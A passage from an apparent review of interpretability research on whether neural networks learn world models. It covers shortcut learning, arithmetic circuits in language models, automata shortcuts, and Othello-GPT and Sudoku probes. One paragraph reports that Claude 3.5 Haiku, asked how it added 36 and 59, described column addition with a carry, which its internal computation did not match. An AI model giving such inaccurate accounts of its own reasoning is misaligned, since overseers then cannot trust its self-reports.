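In the last two rows, Nguyen chose the rule separately for each prediction, after seeing the model's output. Only the back-off procedure in the first row could have made the predictions by itself, and it matched far fewer of them. Nguyen says that the rules describe the model's predictions but do not explain them, since they give no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. Whatever selects the rule inside the network could depend on more word counts, or on a latent state such as which character in the story is holding the ball. A rule and the model can also agree on the top prediction but differ in the other probabilities.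 On Wikipedia, the average distance between the model's distribution and that of the closest rule was 0.39, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed models of three architectures, with up to 12 billion parameters, through training. At each stage, they tried to predict the (log) probability a model gave to a word from a weighted sum of three quantities: how common the word is, its probability in a 5-gram model, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Together, the three explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation at an early peak, and at least 50 per cent after that. The share fell furthest in the largest models, when they already outperformed the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues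 take this as a sign that the larger models had begun to use more complex cues.

These percentages don't measure how much of a model's work is counting words, because any competent predictor will often agree with the counts, even if it has a detailed world model. A word that has often followed a phrase is usually a good guess when the phrase comes up again. Better predictors also seem to move away from the counts. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the models closest to n-gram statistics best predicted how long people's eyes stay on each word. They propose that very good language models have become worse at predicting reading times because they are less close to those statistics.

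### Surface cues

A system can also respond to one feature of an input and ignore the rest. Block mentions ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. It stores a ranked list of keywords with some replies for each. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program could give the same reply to "My father is afraid of nobody". It did well in short conversations, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

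Weizenbaum chose the keywords himself, but a network can learn such cues in training. Any feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data helps reduce errors there, even if it has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many examples in their survey *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues pasted pictures of birds onto photographs of landscapes and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared in front of water and 95 per cent of the landbirds in front of land. The network classified about 97 per cent of test pictures correctly when their backgrounds had the same proportions, but only about 60 per cent of waterbirds in front of land. The background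 clearly affected its answers, but the network must also have used other information, because otherwise it would have classified nearly all of those waterbirds as landbirds.

Niven and Kao (2019) found a more complete failure in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They studied a test that gives a reason and a claim, then asks which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. BERT, a language model released by Google the year before, reached 77 per cent, three points below untrained people. But certain words, such as "not", occurred more often in the correct statements than in the wrong ones. Niven and Kao added a copy of each problem with the claim negated, so that the other statement became the correct one. These words then no longer helped to identify the correct answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. Its score on the original test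 was therefore no evidence that it could follow an argument.

Larger models can still rely on surface cues. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" made BERT more likely to fill the gap that followed with "pilot". In their own models, a word's similarity in meaning to its context correlated with its probability throughout training, even after they controlled for word frequency and 5-gram counts. The correlation alone does not show that similarity influences the predictions, because coherent texts tend to stay on one subject, so a good predictor would also give related words higher probability. Stronger evidence comes from studies they cite from 2023 to 2025, which test cases where the cue points to the wrong word. In these cases, models with more parameters and more training data still favoured common word sequences and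 words related to the context, and the tendency sometimes grew with scale.

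## Narrow rules and shortcut algorithms

A rule based on a surface cue, such as the background of a photograph, fails when the cue no longer matches the answer. Other rules are always right but give little information about the answer. For instance, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, but this doesn't determine which even number it is. A network that combined many such rules could get sums right without following any procedure people learn for addition.

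### Arithmetic by many small rules

Children learn to add column by column from the right, carrying a digit where necessary, which works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues investigated whether language models do anything similar. They studied four openly available models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They kept the numbers small enough for each to be a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B), so a model had to give its whole answer in one step.

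A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another, and *neurons* then transform the information at each position. To find which parts matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama3-8B on 226 − 68 and replaced the activations of one attention head, or of one layer of neurons, with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17. A part matters if replacing its activations makes the correct answer, 158, less likely and the other problem's answer, 38, more likely. Only a few attention heads had this effect. They copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer.

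These parts form a *circuit*, a subset of the network that does a particular job. Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with their averages. On a scale where 0 per cent is the right answer's score when everything is averaged and 100 per cent is its score in the full model, the circuit reached 96 per cent. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for a good result. Each of the four arithmetic operations needs its own selection of neurons, and about 45 per cent of the neurons important for one operation matter only for that operation.

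Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to the range of one operand, a remainder after division, a pattern of digits, or two equal operands. Suppose four neurons are active for 226 − 68, and each gives one point to every number that fits its rule. The first is the neuron for results between 150 and 180, and the other three are invented for the example.

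| Rule | 148 | 153 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, although none of them requires exact subtraction. Without the rule about even numbers, 153 would tie with 158, unless another neuron boosted results that end in 8.

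Real models have this kind of redundancy. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They then switched off, for each problem, neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true of versions of that model saved earlier in training, so the rules do not seem to have replaced some earlier method.

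Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorized sums or a robust algorithm. Other researchers had just described a network trained on Othello in the same terms. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule. The criterion was lenient, since a neuron counted as a match if the rule fitted about 60 per cent of the problems that activated it most. The account also explains the models' mistakes less well than their successes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, though the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

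### A rough sum and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a simplified replacement for parts of the network, made of units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and checked the results by intervening on the model itself. Features that respond to a number near 36 and another near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92, which gives the rough size of the answer. In parallel, the final digits 6 and 9 activate an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums, which favours answers that end in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

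Column addition also begins with 6 + 9 = 15, but then has to carry the 1 to the tens. Here, a rough sum that is off by less than five makes the carry unnecessary. A larger error would shift the answer by ten.

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation, presumably learned from texts about arithmetic, does not match the computation they found inside the model.

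The table entry for 6 and 9 is narrow in what it computes but useful in many contexts. It was also active when the model had to complete the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this kind of reuse in three Llama models. They found that each model uses a small set of the same neurons for plain sums, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the same circuit serves all three formats but sometimes ends up in the wrong state. However, the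 copied activations come from the later layers of a run with the same numbers, where a probe can already read the answer. The repair therefore shows that these neurons can deliver the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model works it out.

### Heuristics or one algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that a single algorithm explains addition in three models much like those of Nikankin and colleagues. They found that a model's activations for a number a are close to a combination of these quantities:

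a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair acts like a dial with T marks. On the dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6. Adding 59 turns it through five full circles and nine more marks, so it ends at 5. The dial with 100 marks ends at 95, and the first quantity, which grows with the number, distinguishes 95 from 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier research on small networks trained on modular addition.

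To test whether the models use the dials, the researchers replaced the activations for one number with values calculated from the formula. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activations. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the formula preserved less of the effect than a purely statistical summary of the same size, so the activations must contain some further structure.

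The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds when the result has a remainder of 3 after division by 5 could be responding to the dial with five marks. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but consider them one part of a more varied mechanism. The remaining question is how much the dials contribute to the answer, and whether all the parts amount to one algorithm. GPT-J got only 80.5 per cent of sums with numbers below 100 right, so if it uses the Clock algorithm, it does so imprecisely.

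Other findings are closer to the school method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and confirms with interventions that they contribute to the answer. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), when models add several numbers, their activations for each digit of the answer also group by the carry from the previous column. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects to similar evidence from probes, because a model may encode the carry without using it. It also doubts that the circuits found so far reflect what models do, because the carry is essential to addition. The example of 36 + 59 weakens this second objection, since a sufficiently good rough sum can replace the carry.

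All these experiments used models released between 2021 and 2024, and nearly all required an immediate answer, so they do not show how a current model adds long numbers when it can write out its working.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a model using a borrowed method that clearly differs from the process behind the data. The months form a cycle of twelve, but Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about them with ordinary base-10 addition. The paper identifies 28 neurons in one layer that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching off every other neuron in the layer lowered accuracy on addition only from 95 to 86 per cent. Nearly all the neurons in that layer that matter for questions about months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

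### Updating a state without going step by step

A person who counts six months on from August passes through every month on the way to February. Someone who calculates 8 + 6 − 12 = 2 gets the same answer without passing through any of them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied such alternatives for finite automata in general. They write an automaton's rules as a function δ that gives the next state q from the current state and the next symbol σ:

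q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

The network receives T symbols and has to output the state after each one. A *recurrent* network, which carries an internal state from one symbol to the next, can do this by learning δ and applying it T times. A transformer usually has far fewer than T layers, so it cannot use one layer for each update.

Consider a counter that runs through the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to 0. The symbol 1 advances it by one state, and the symbol 0 leaves it where it is. If it starts at 0, eight moves might take it through these states:

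| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after the move | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This takes eight updates, each of which depends on the one before. It is quicker to add up all the moves at once, which gives 6, and take the remainder after division by 4, which is 2. One attention layer can collect the total because it can draw on every earlier position at the same time.

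A third method combines neighbouring moves in pairs. The four pairs advance the counter by 2, 1, 2 and 1. Combining those gives 3 and 3, and a final round gives 6, which again leaves 2. Each round doubles the number of moves each total covers, so 100 moves take seven rounds and a million take twenty.

Pairing works for every finite automaton because each move can be written as a table listing where it sends each state. For the counter, the symbol 1 sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0. Two such tables combine into one table of the same size, and a sequence of tables can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

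Liu and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than T. They also limit how fast the width of the layers can grow, since otherwise a lookup table of every possible sequence would count. They prove the following results for transformers:

| Automaton | Number of layers |
|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | Proportional to log T is enough |
| Any *solvable* automaton | A number that does not depend on T is enough |
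| Positions on a line with a wall at each end | Two are enough |
| Any non-solvable automaton | No fixed number is enough for all T, under a standard assumption |

The second result uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem from 1965, which shows how to break automata into simple components, much as a whole number can be factored into primes. For solvable automata, the components are counters like the one above and memory units that a symbol can reset. The number of layers depends on the automaton's number of states, and the width can grow very steeply as the number of states increases.

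In the third case, the construction finds the last time the walker reached a wall and adds up the moves since then. Adding up all the moves can give the wrong position. For example, a walker at the left wall who tries to step left and then steps right ends up one place from the wall, but the two moves add up to zero.

The standard example of a non-solvable automaton tracks the order of five objects as someone rearranges them. The last result in the table assumes that two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which complexity theorists expect but nobody has proved.

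### What training finds

Proving that a transformer can represent a solution does not guarantee that training will find it, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 per cent of states right on new sequences. Memorization cannot explain this, because training used at most a million sequences, and even an alphabet of two symbols allows about 10³⁰ sequences of that length. But individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training continued.

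The networks also did well with less information. One network, trained only on whether the four-state counter was at 0, learned to predict this with 99.9 per cent accuracy. But when training revealed the state at only a small fraction of steps, transformers could fail on the five-object task, while a recurrent network learned it reliably.

Larger differences appeared on sequences unlike those in training. Liu and colleagues tested a two-state counter, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In training, each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a sequence of 100 symbols contained about 50 1s and almost never more than 70. Accuracy fell when they made 1s more or less common, and it was lower for counts that had been rare in training. This fits the explanation that the network adds up the 1s and then applies a learned rule for which totals are odd. Such a network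 would not have learned whether 90 is odd or even if it had never seen that total. A network that switches between "odd" and "even" after each 1 does not need to represent the total.

Transformers also failed on longer sequences. Changing how they represent positions helped but did not solve the problem. The recurrent network made no errors in either test. A transformer did equally well when Liu and colleagues trained it to output each state before computing the next and to give more weight to recent symbols. This transformer works step by step, so it loses the speed of the shortcut.

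In principle, a shortcut can be exactly right for every sequence of length T, but the trained networks had learned only part of one. Liu and colleagues connect this to the surface cues of earlier research, because a total that is not a state of the automaton is also a feature that works only where the training data cover it.

### Later work on state tracking

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas examined which shortcuts transformers learn by training GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes to track the order of three or five objects. Many other tasks reduce to the version with five. Tracking the variables in a program that repeatedly swaps five of them is the same problem, and *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses such programs to test models that simulate code execution.

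If a network combines moves in pairs, each layer should double the length of the sequences for which a probe can read off the final state. Li, Guo and Andreas found this pattern in many of the models, and replacing activations gave matching results. Other models first worked out whether the reordering took an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the exact order by something like pairing. The researchers found no evidence that any model went step by step or solved the whole task in a fixed number of layers. As with the network trained on XOR, passing these tests does not prove that a model uses a particular method.

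Which method a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of its training data. With either method, models were accurate up to about the training length of 100 moves and then became much worse. Models that used pairing alone tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. The other models could still answer the odd-or-even question correctly at lengths where they got the full order wrong.

The depth theorems do not predict how well a trained network handles longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two tasks that look almost the same. In one, the network must recognize strings made from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa". In the other, the blocks are "ab" and "aabb". Performance on longer strings differed sharply between the two tasks, and no existing theory explained why.

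Writing out the intermediate states helps in some cases. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can teach a one-layer transformer to track certain automata this way, although how far it generalizes depends on the automaton's algebraic structure. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) finds that transformers that wrote out their steps still generalized weakly to longer sequences. A network that writes out its steps has therefore not necessarily learned a rule it can apply to sequences of any length.

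### Whether an exact shortcut is a model of the process

Suppose a network computes the state of the four-state counter by summing the moves, and makes no mistakes on sequences of the length it was built for. It arguably has a world model, because its activations encode the correct state after every move and its outputs use that state. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires little more, since it covers states and not the effects of actions. Liu and colleagues likewise call shortcuts perfectly valid ways to represent the computation. How the network reaches a state may matter no more than whether someone multiplies 12 by 15 by long multiplication or by doubling 90.

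The opposite answer is that a world model has to preserve how states change as well as what they are, and this network doesn't compute each state from the previous one. An intervention could distinguish it from a network that does. After the first four moves in the example, the counter is at 3. Suppose a researcher changes the activations that encode this state so that they encode 0. In a network that updates step by step, the remaining moves would take the counter from 0 to 3, so the final state would be 3 instead of 2. The summing network would still output 2, because it computes the final state from the moves without using the earlier state.

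A network that combines moves in pairs falls between the two. It may never use the state after four moves either, but one of its activations represents the combined effect of the last four moves, "advance by three". If the researcher changes this activation to represent "advance by one", the final state becomes 0, as it would if those moves had advanced the counter by one. The network uses information about how states change, but for groups of moves rather than single moves. This information applies from any starting state, so in one respect it contains more than a record of the states the counter has passed through.

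Training can also encourage a network to represent single steps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a transformer learned to predict its own next internal state while tracking rearrangements of five objects. A small recurrent model trained on these transitions still worked on sequences longer than those in training.

The summing network models the counter's position but not how one state leads to the next. It can predict the state that a given list of moves produces, but not what would happen if someone reset the counter halfway through, unless its training data included resets.

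## Internal states that keep only what the task needs

A network can also track a state but leave out distinctions that its training never requires. If two situations always have the same correct answer, the network can treat them as one without making more errors. This simplified state may be enough for the training task but not for another.

### Positions that allow the same moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a line with five positions as a test case. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The only illegal moves are a step left from position 1 and a step right from position 5. A network learns to predict the next move from long records of such walks.

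To predict a legal move, the network only needs to determine whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Vafa, Chang and colleagues call this grouping the *next-token coarsening* of the states. If φ(x) is the state after a record x, two records x and x′ belong to the same group q when their states allow the same next tokens:

q(x) = q(x′) if and only if Next(φ(x)) = Next(φ(x′))

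On the line, this merges positions 2, 3 and 4 and leaves 1 and 5 by themselves.

The three groups do not contain enough information to follow the walk. A step left leads to the left end from position 2 but not from position 3. A recurrent network that carried only the group from one step to the next would soon predict illegal moves. But a transformer has access to all the earlier moves at every step. It could work out the exact position, use it to find the group, and keep only the group in the layers that produce its output.

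Positions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, but "left, left" is legal only from position 3. The difference between them can therefore matter later in the sequence, unlike the colours of the disks in cumulative Connect-4.

### Situations with the same value

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a different kind of merging can occur. Grimm and colleagues described it in 2020 in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that plans ahead uses a model of its environment to calculate how good each state is. For a given policy, it works out the average of

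r + γv(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is the value of that state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of value functions v, if this calculation gives the same result with either of them in every state. The model may predict the wrong next state, as long as that state has the same value as the right one.

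Suppose the walker earns one point for reaching either end of the line, where the walk stops, and γ is 0.9. If it always takes the shortest route, positions 2 and 4 are worth 1 point each and position 3 is worth 0.9. A model that confused left and right at position 3 would wrongly predict that a step left leads to position 4, but it would still calculate the correct value of 0.9. This task only requires the distance to the nearer end, so a model can merge 2 with 4. If it only had to predict legal moves, it could merge 2, 3 and 4.

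The confusion matters if the reward at the right end becomes two points. The walker should now go right from position 3, but under the faulty model the best step is left, to position 2. There, the model assigns a return to position 3 a value of 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 points, more than the one point at the left end, so the walker goes back and forth between 2 and 3 forever.

Grimm and colleagues show that fewer models are value equivalent when the sets of policies and value functions are larger. If the sets include every policy and value function, the model has to match the real environment. An agent trained for many goals can therefore merge fewer states than one trained for a single goal.

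### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, researchers have a more complicated state to look for. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares played, so working out the colours requires applying the rules.

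In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move in games of Othello. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases for the first version and 5.17 per cent for the second, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorization, they trained a third version on random games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 per cent.

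They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. In the version trained on random games, linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. In the championship version, this probe's lowest error rate was 9.4 per cent.

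To find out whether the network uses the board, the researchers picked one disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a disc of the opposite colour. They repeated this in every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers also receive information that the first edit does not reach. The edits could change the predictions to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network therefore used its encoding of the board, at least in the situations they tested.

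Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose one activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". When Black is about to move, +1 means a black disc, but one move later it means a white disc. A linear probe for "black" gives this activation the same weight on every turn, so it cannot account for the change. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work once the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

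Linear probes also make editing simpler, because a researcher can move the activations along the direction that a probe identifies. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports that such edits almost always limited the network to moves that were legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, although this similarity does not show that all seven models use the features in the same way.

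### Many narrow rules behind one board

A person following a game would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this directly because it finishes computing the board only in its later layers, and its earlier layers can't use that result when they process the next move. It has to recompute much of the board from the list of moves each time.

In 2024, several researchers studied how it does this and found many rules that each apply to a few squares. When the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 already hold discs, one neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. When it is wrong, later layers correct the board. The neuron applies this rule only to these squares, although the game works the same way in every row.

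Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the layers detected about 75 per cent of them almost without error. Switching off one of these neurons lowered the probability of its move by about 1.5 per cent on average, so the network did not depend heavily on any single one. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because corner squares, for example, are never legal in the first few moves.

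The researchers' best guess was that the whole procedure is a bag of heuristics, much like Llama3-8B's arithmetic, but they could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm. Either way, the narrow rules produce a board that the network then uses, so the board can still count as a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

### Random games and championship games

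In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their tests for automata to both versions of Othello-GPT. The compression test uses two games that reach the same board. They generated 30 continuations after one game, and the network failed if it did not also allow all of them after the other. The distinction test uses two different boards and measures precision, the share of the network's distinctions that were correct, and recall, the share of the real distinctions that it made.

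| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version trained on random games came close to recovering the automaton, while the version trained on championship games failed to treat move sequences alike when they led to the same board. Some of the championship version's low scores may reflect the data rather than a faulty internal representation of the board. The order of moves in a championship game might give clues about the players, which a good predictor would use even when the board is the same. The tests also counted a move as rejected if the network gave it a probability below 1 per cent, but experts hardly ever play some legal moves.

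A second experiment avoided these problems by checking only whether the network's own moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues let each version play whole games but sometimes replaced its choice with another legal move. Without replacements, both versions always produced legal games. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced at random, the random-game version produced a legal game 97 per cent of the time, but the championship version only 5 per cent.

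Random games contain many strange positions, so a network trained on them has to distinguish boards that experts never reach. A random replacement may lead the championship version to a position unlike any in its training data. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of moves, because the random-game version also trained on almost 180 times as many games.

### Testing what a network carries over

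An ordinary probe, which reads a network's activations, can show that the network encodes a state, but not whether it will rely on that state when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues designed the *inductive bias probe* to test this, and also applied it to planetary orbits. It examines how a network handles other inputs after learning from a few examples. With so few examples, the network has to guess, and its guesses reveal its inductive bias.

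The researchers randomly assign a 0 or a 1 to each position on the five-position line, for example 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. They label 100 records with the number assigned to the walker's position and *fine-tune* the network (train it a little further) on these examples. They then collect its outputs for other records. They do this 100 times, each time with new random labels and a fresh copy of the original network.

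If m is the function that the network has learned from one set of labels, two quantities summarize the results:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)) when x and x′ lead to the same state

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) when x and x′ lead to different states

In R-IB and D-IB, R stands for *respecting* the state, D for *distinguishing* it, and IB for inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means that the outputs carry no information about the state. A network that responded to the exact list of moves might give different outputs for "right, stay" and "stay, right", which would lower R-IB. One that kept only the three groups would give the same output for positions 2, 3 and 4, which would lower D-IB. As with the tests for automata, both scores are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB.

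They tested five kinds of network: a transformer, a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a state from step to step.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
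| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, every network's top prediction was always legal on the line and legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet even on the line, the networks often gave different outputs for two records that led to the same position. Scores were higher for lines with fewer positions. In Othello, training on games did not clearly improve the transformer's inductive bias, since an untrained transformer had about the same R-IB (0.71) and a higher D-IB (0.84).

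The Othello scores cover only the opening, so they give no information about later positions, where most of the board is full. A network could do well on ordinary games just by checking which squares are in the record, because two games that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order. Vafa, Chang and colleagues prevented this by using 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders.

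### Wrong boards with the right moves

To find out whether the networks group states by their legal moves, Vafa, Chang and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. If a network fully merged states with the same legal moves, D-IB would be zero for the first kind of pair. In Othello, it was between 0.46 and 0.55 for boards with the same legal moves and between 0.61 and 0.80 for boards with different ones. On the line, the ranges were 0.63 to 0.87 and 0.71 to 0.95, respectively.

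Every network had a lower score for states with the same legal moves, as the hypothesis predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant, although some of those on the line are not much larger than their standard errors. But none of the scores is near zero. The networks tended to confuse positions 2, 3 and 4 with each other more than other pairs, but they still told them apart much of the time.

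In a more direct experiment, researchers took networks trained on a million Othello games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the real board exactly. For example, suppose a player wants to use an empty square, and the next three squares in the row hold "theirs, theirs, mine". The move is legal because it traps two opposing discs. If the network predicts "theirs, mine, mine", it has one disc wrong, but the move is still legal on the predicted board because it traps the first disc.

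This is consistent with the success of ordinary probes. An error rate of 1.7 per cent per square means about one wrong square on an average board, so a probe can read almost every square correctly and still rarely get the whole board right. The two experiments also used different networks and different amounts of training data.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

The Othello network at least represents the board square by square. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, but the rules concern its rows, columns and three-by-three boxes, each of which must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The model solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles completely.

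They trained linear probes on the model's activations after it had received all the clues and just before it placed its first digit. Probes for the digit in each cell were only about 80 per cent accurate. Probes for whether a given row, column or box contained a digit were perfect in the middle layers, as were probes for whether a digit could still go into a given cell.

The last two results are closely related. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. Suppose the model represents each of these facts by a separate vector in its activations, and the candidate by their sum. If all the separate vectors are equally long and perpendicular, a digit's candidate vectors for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share a row, column or box, and 2/3 when they share two of these. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the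 same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65 in the sixth layer, and almost zero for cells that share none.

This representation can merge different grids. Suppose row 1 has a 4 in column 1 and a 7 in column 4, and row 2 has a 7 in column 1 and a 4 in column 4. Swapping these 4s and 7s leaves the same digits in every row, column and box. The empty cells therefore have the same candidates, and both grids can be completed in the same ways. Unlike merging positions 2 and 3 on the line, this causes no problems later in the puzzle. It would matter only for another task, such as reporting the digit in the top left corner.

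The model may still encode individual cells in a way that linear probes miss, as the first probes missed the board in Othello-GPT. Some experiments also give weaker evidence than others that the model uses the rows, columns and boxes. In one, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations as if the digit that the model was about to place were already in the cell's row, column and box. In the middle layers, this changed the model's top choice in more than 99 per cent of cases. But the same edit changed it almost as often in the earliest layer, where the model had not yet formed its representation of rows, columns and boxes, so the edit could have changed the choice just by disrupting the model's processing in general.

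One attention head reads mainly from columns 4 to 6. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced its output with an average, the scores of digits that would break the rules in those columns rose by 1.43 points, while the scores of rule-breaking digits in other columns fell by 0.17. The head therefore helps enforce the rules in its own columns. They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one candidate left. Switching off the neurons for a cell lowered the probability of the correct digit there by 0.59 on average, but did not reduce the score for another cell that was also ready to fill. These results come from one model and one type of puzzle.

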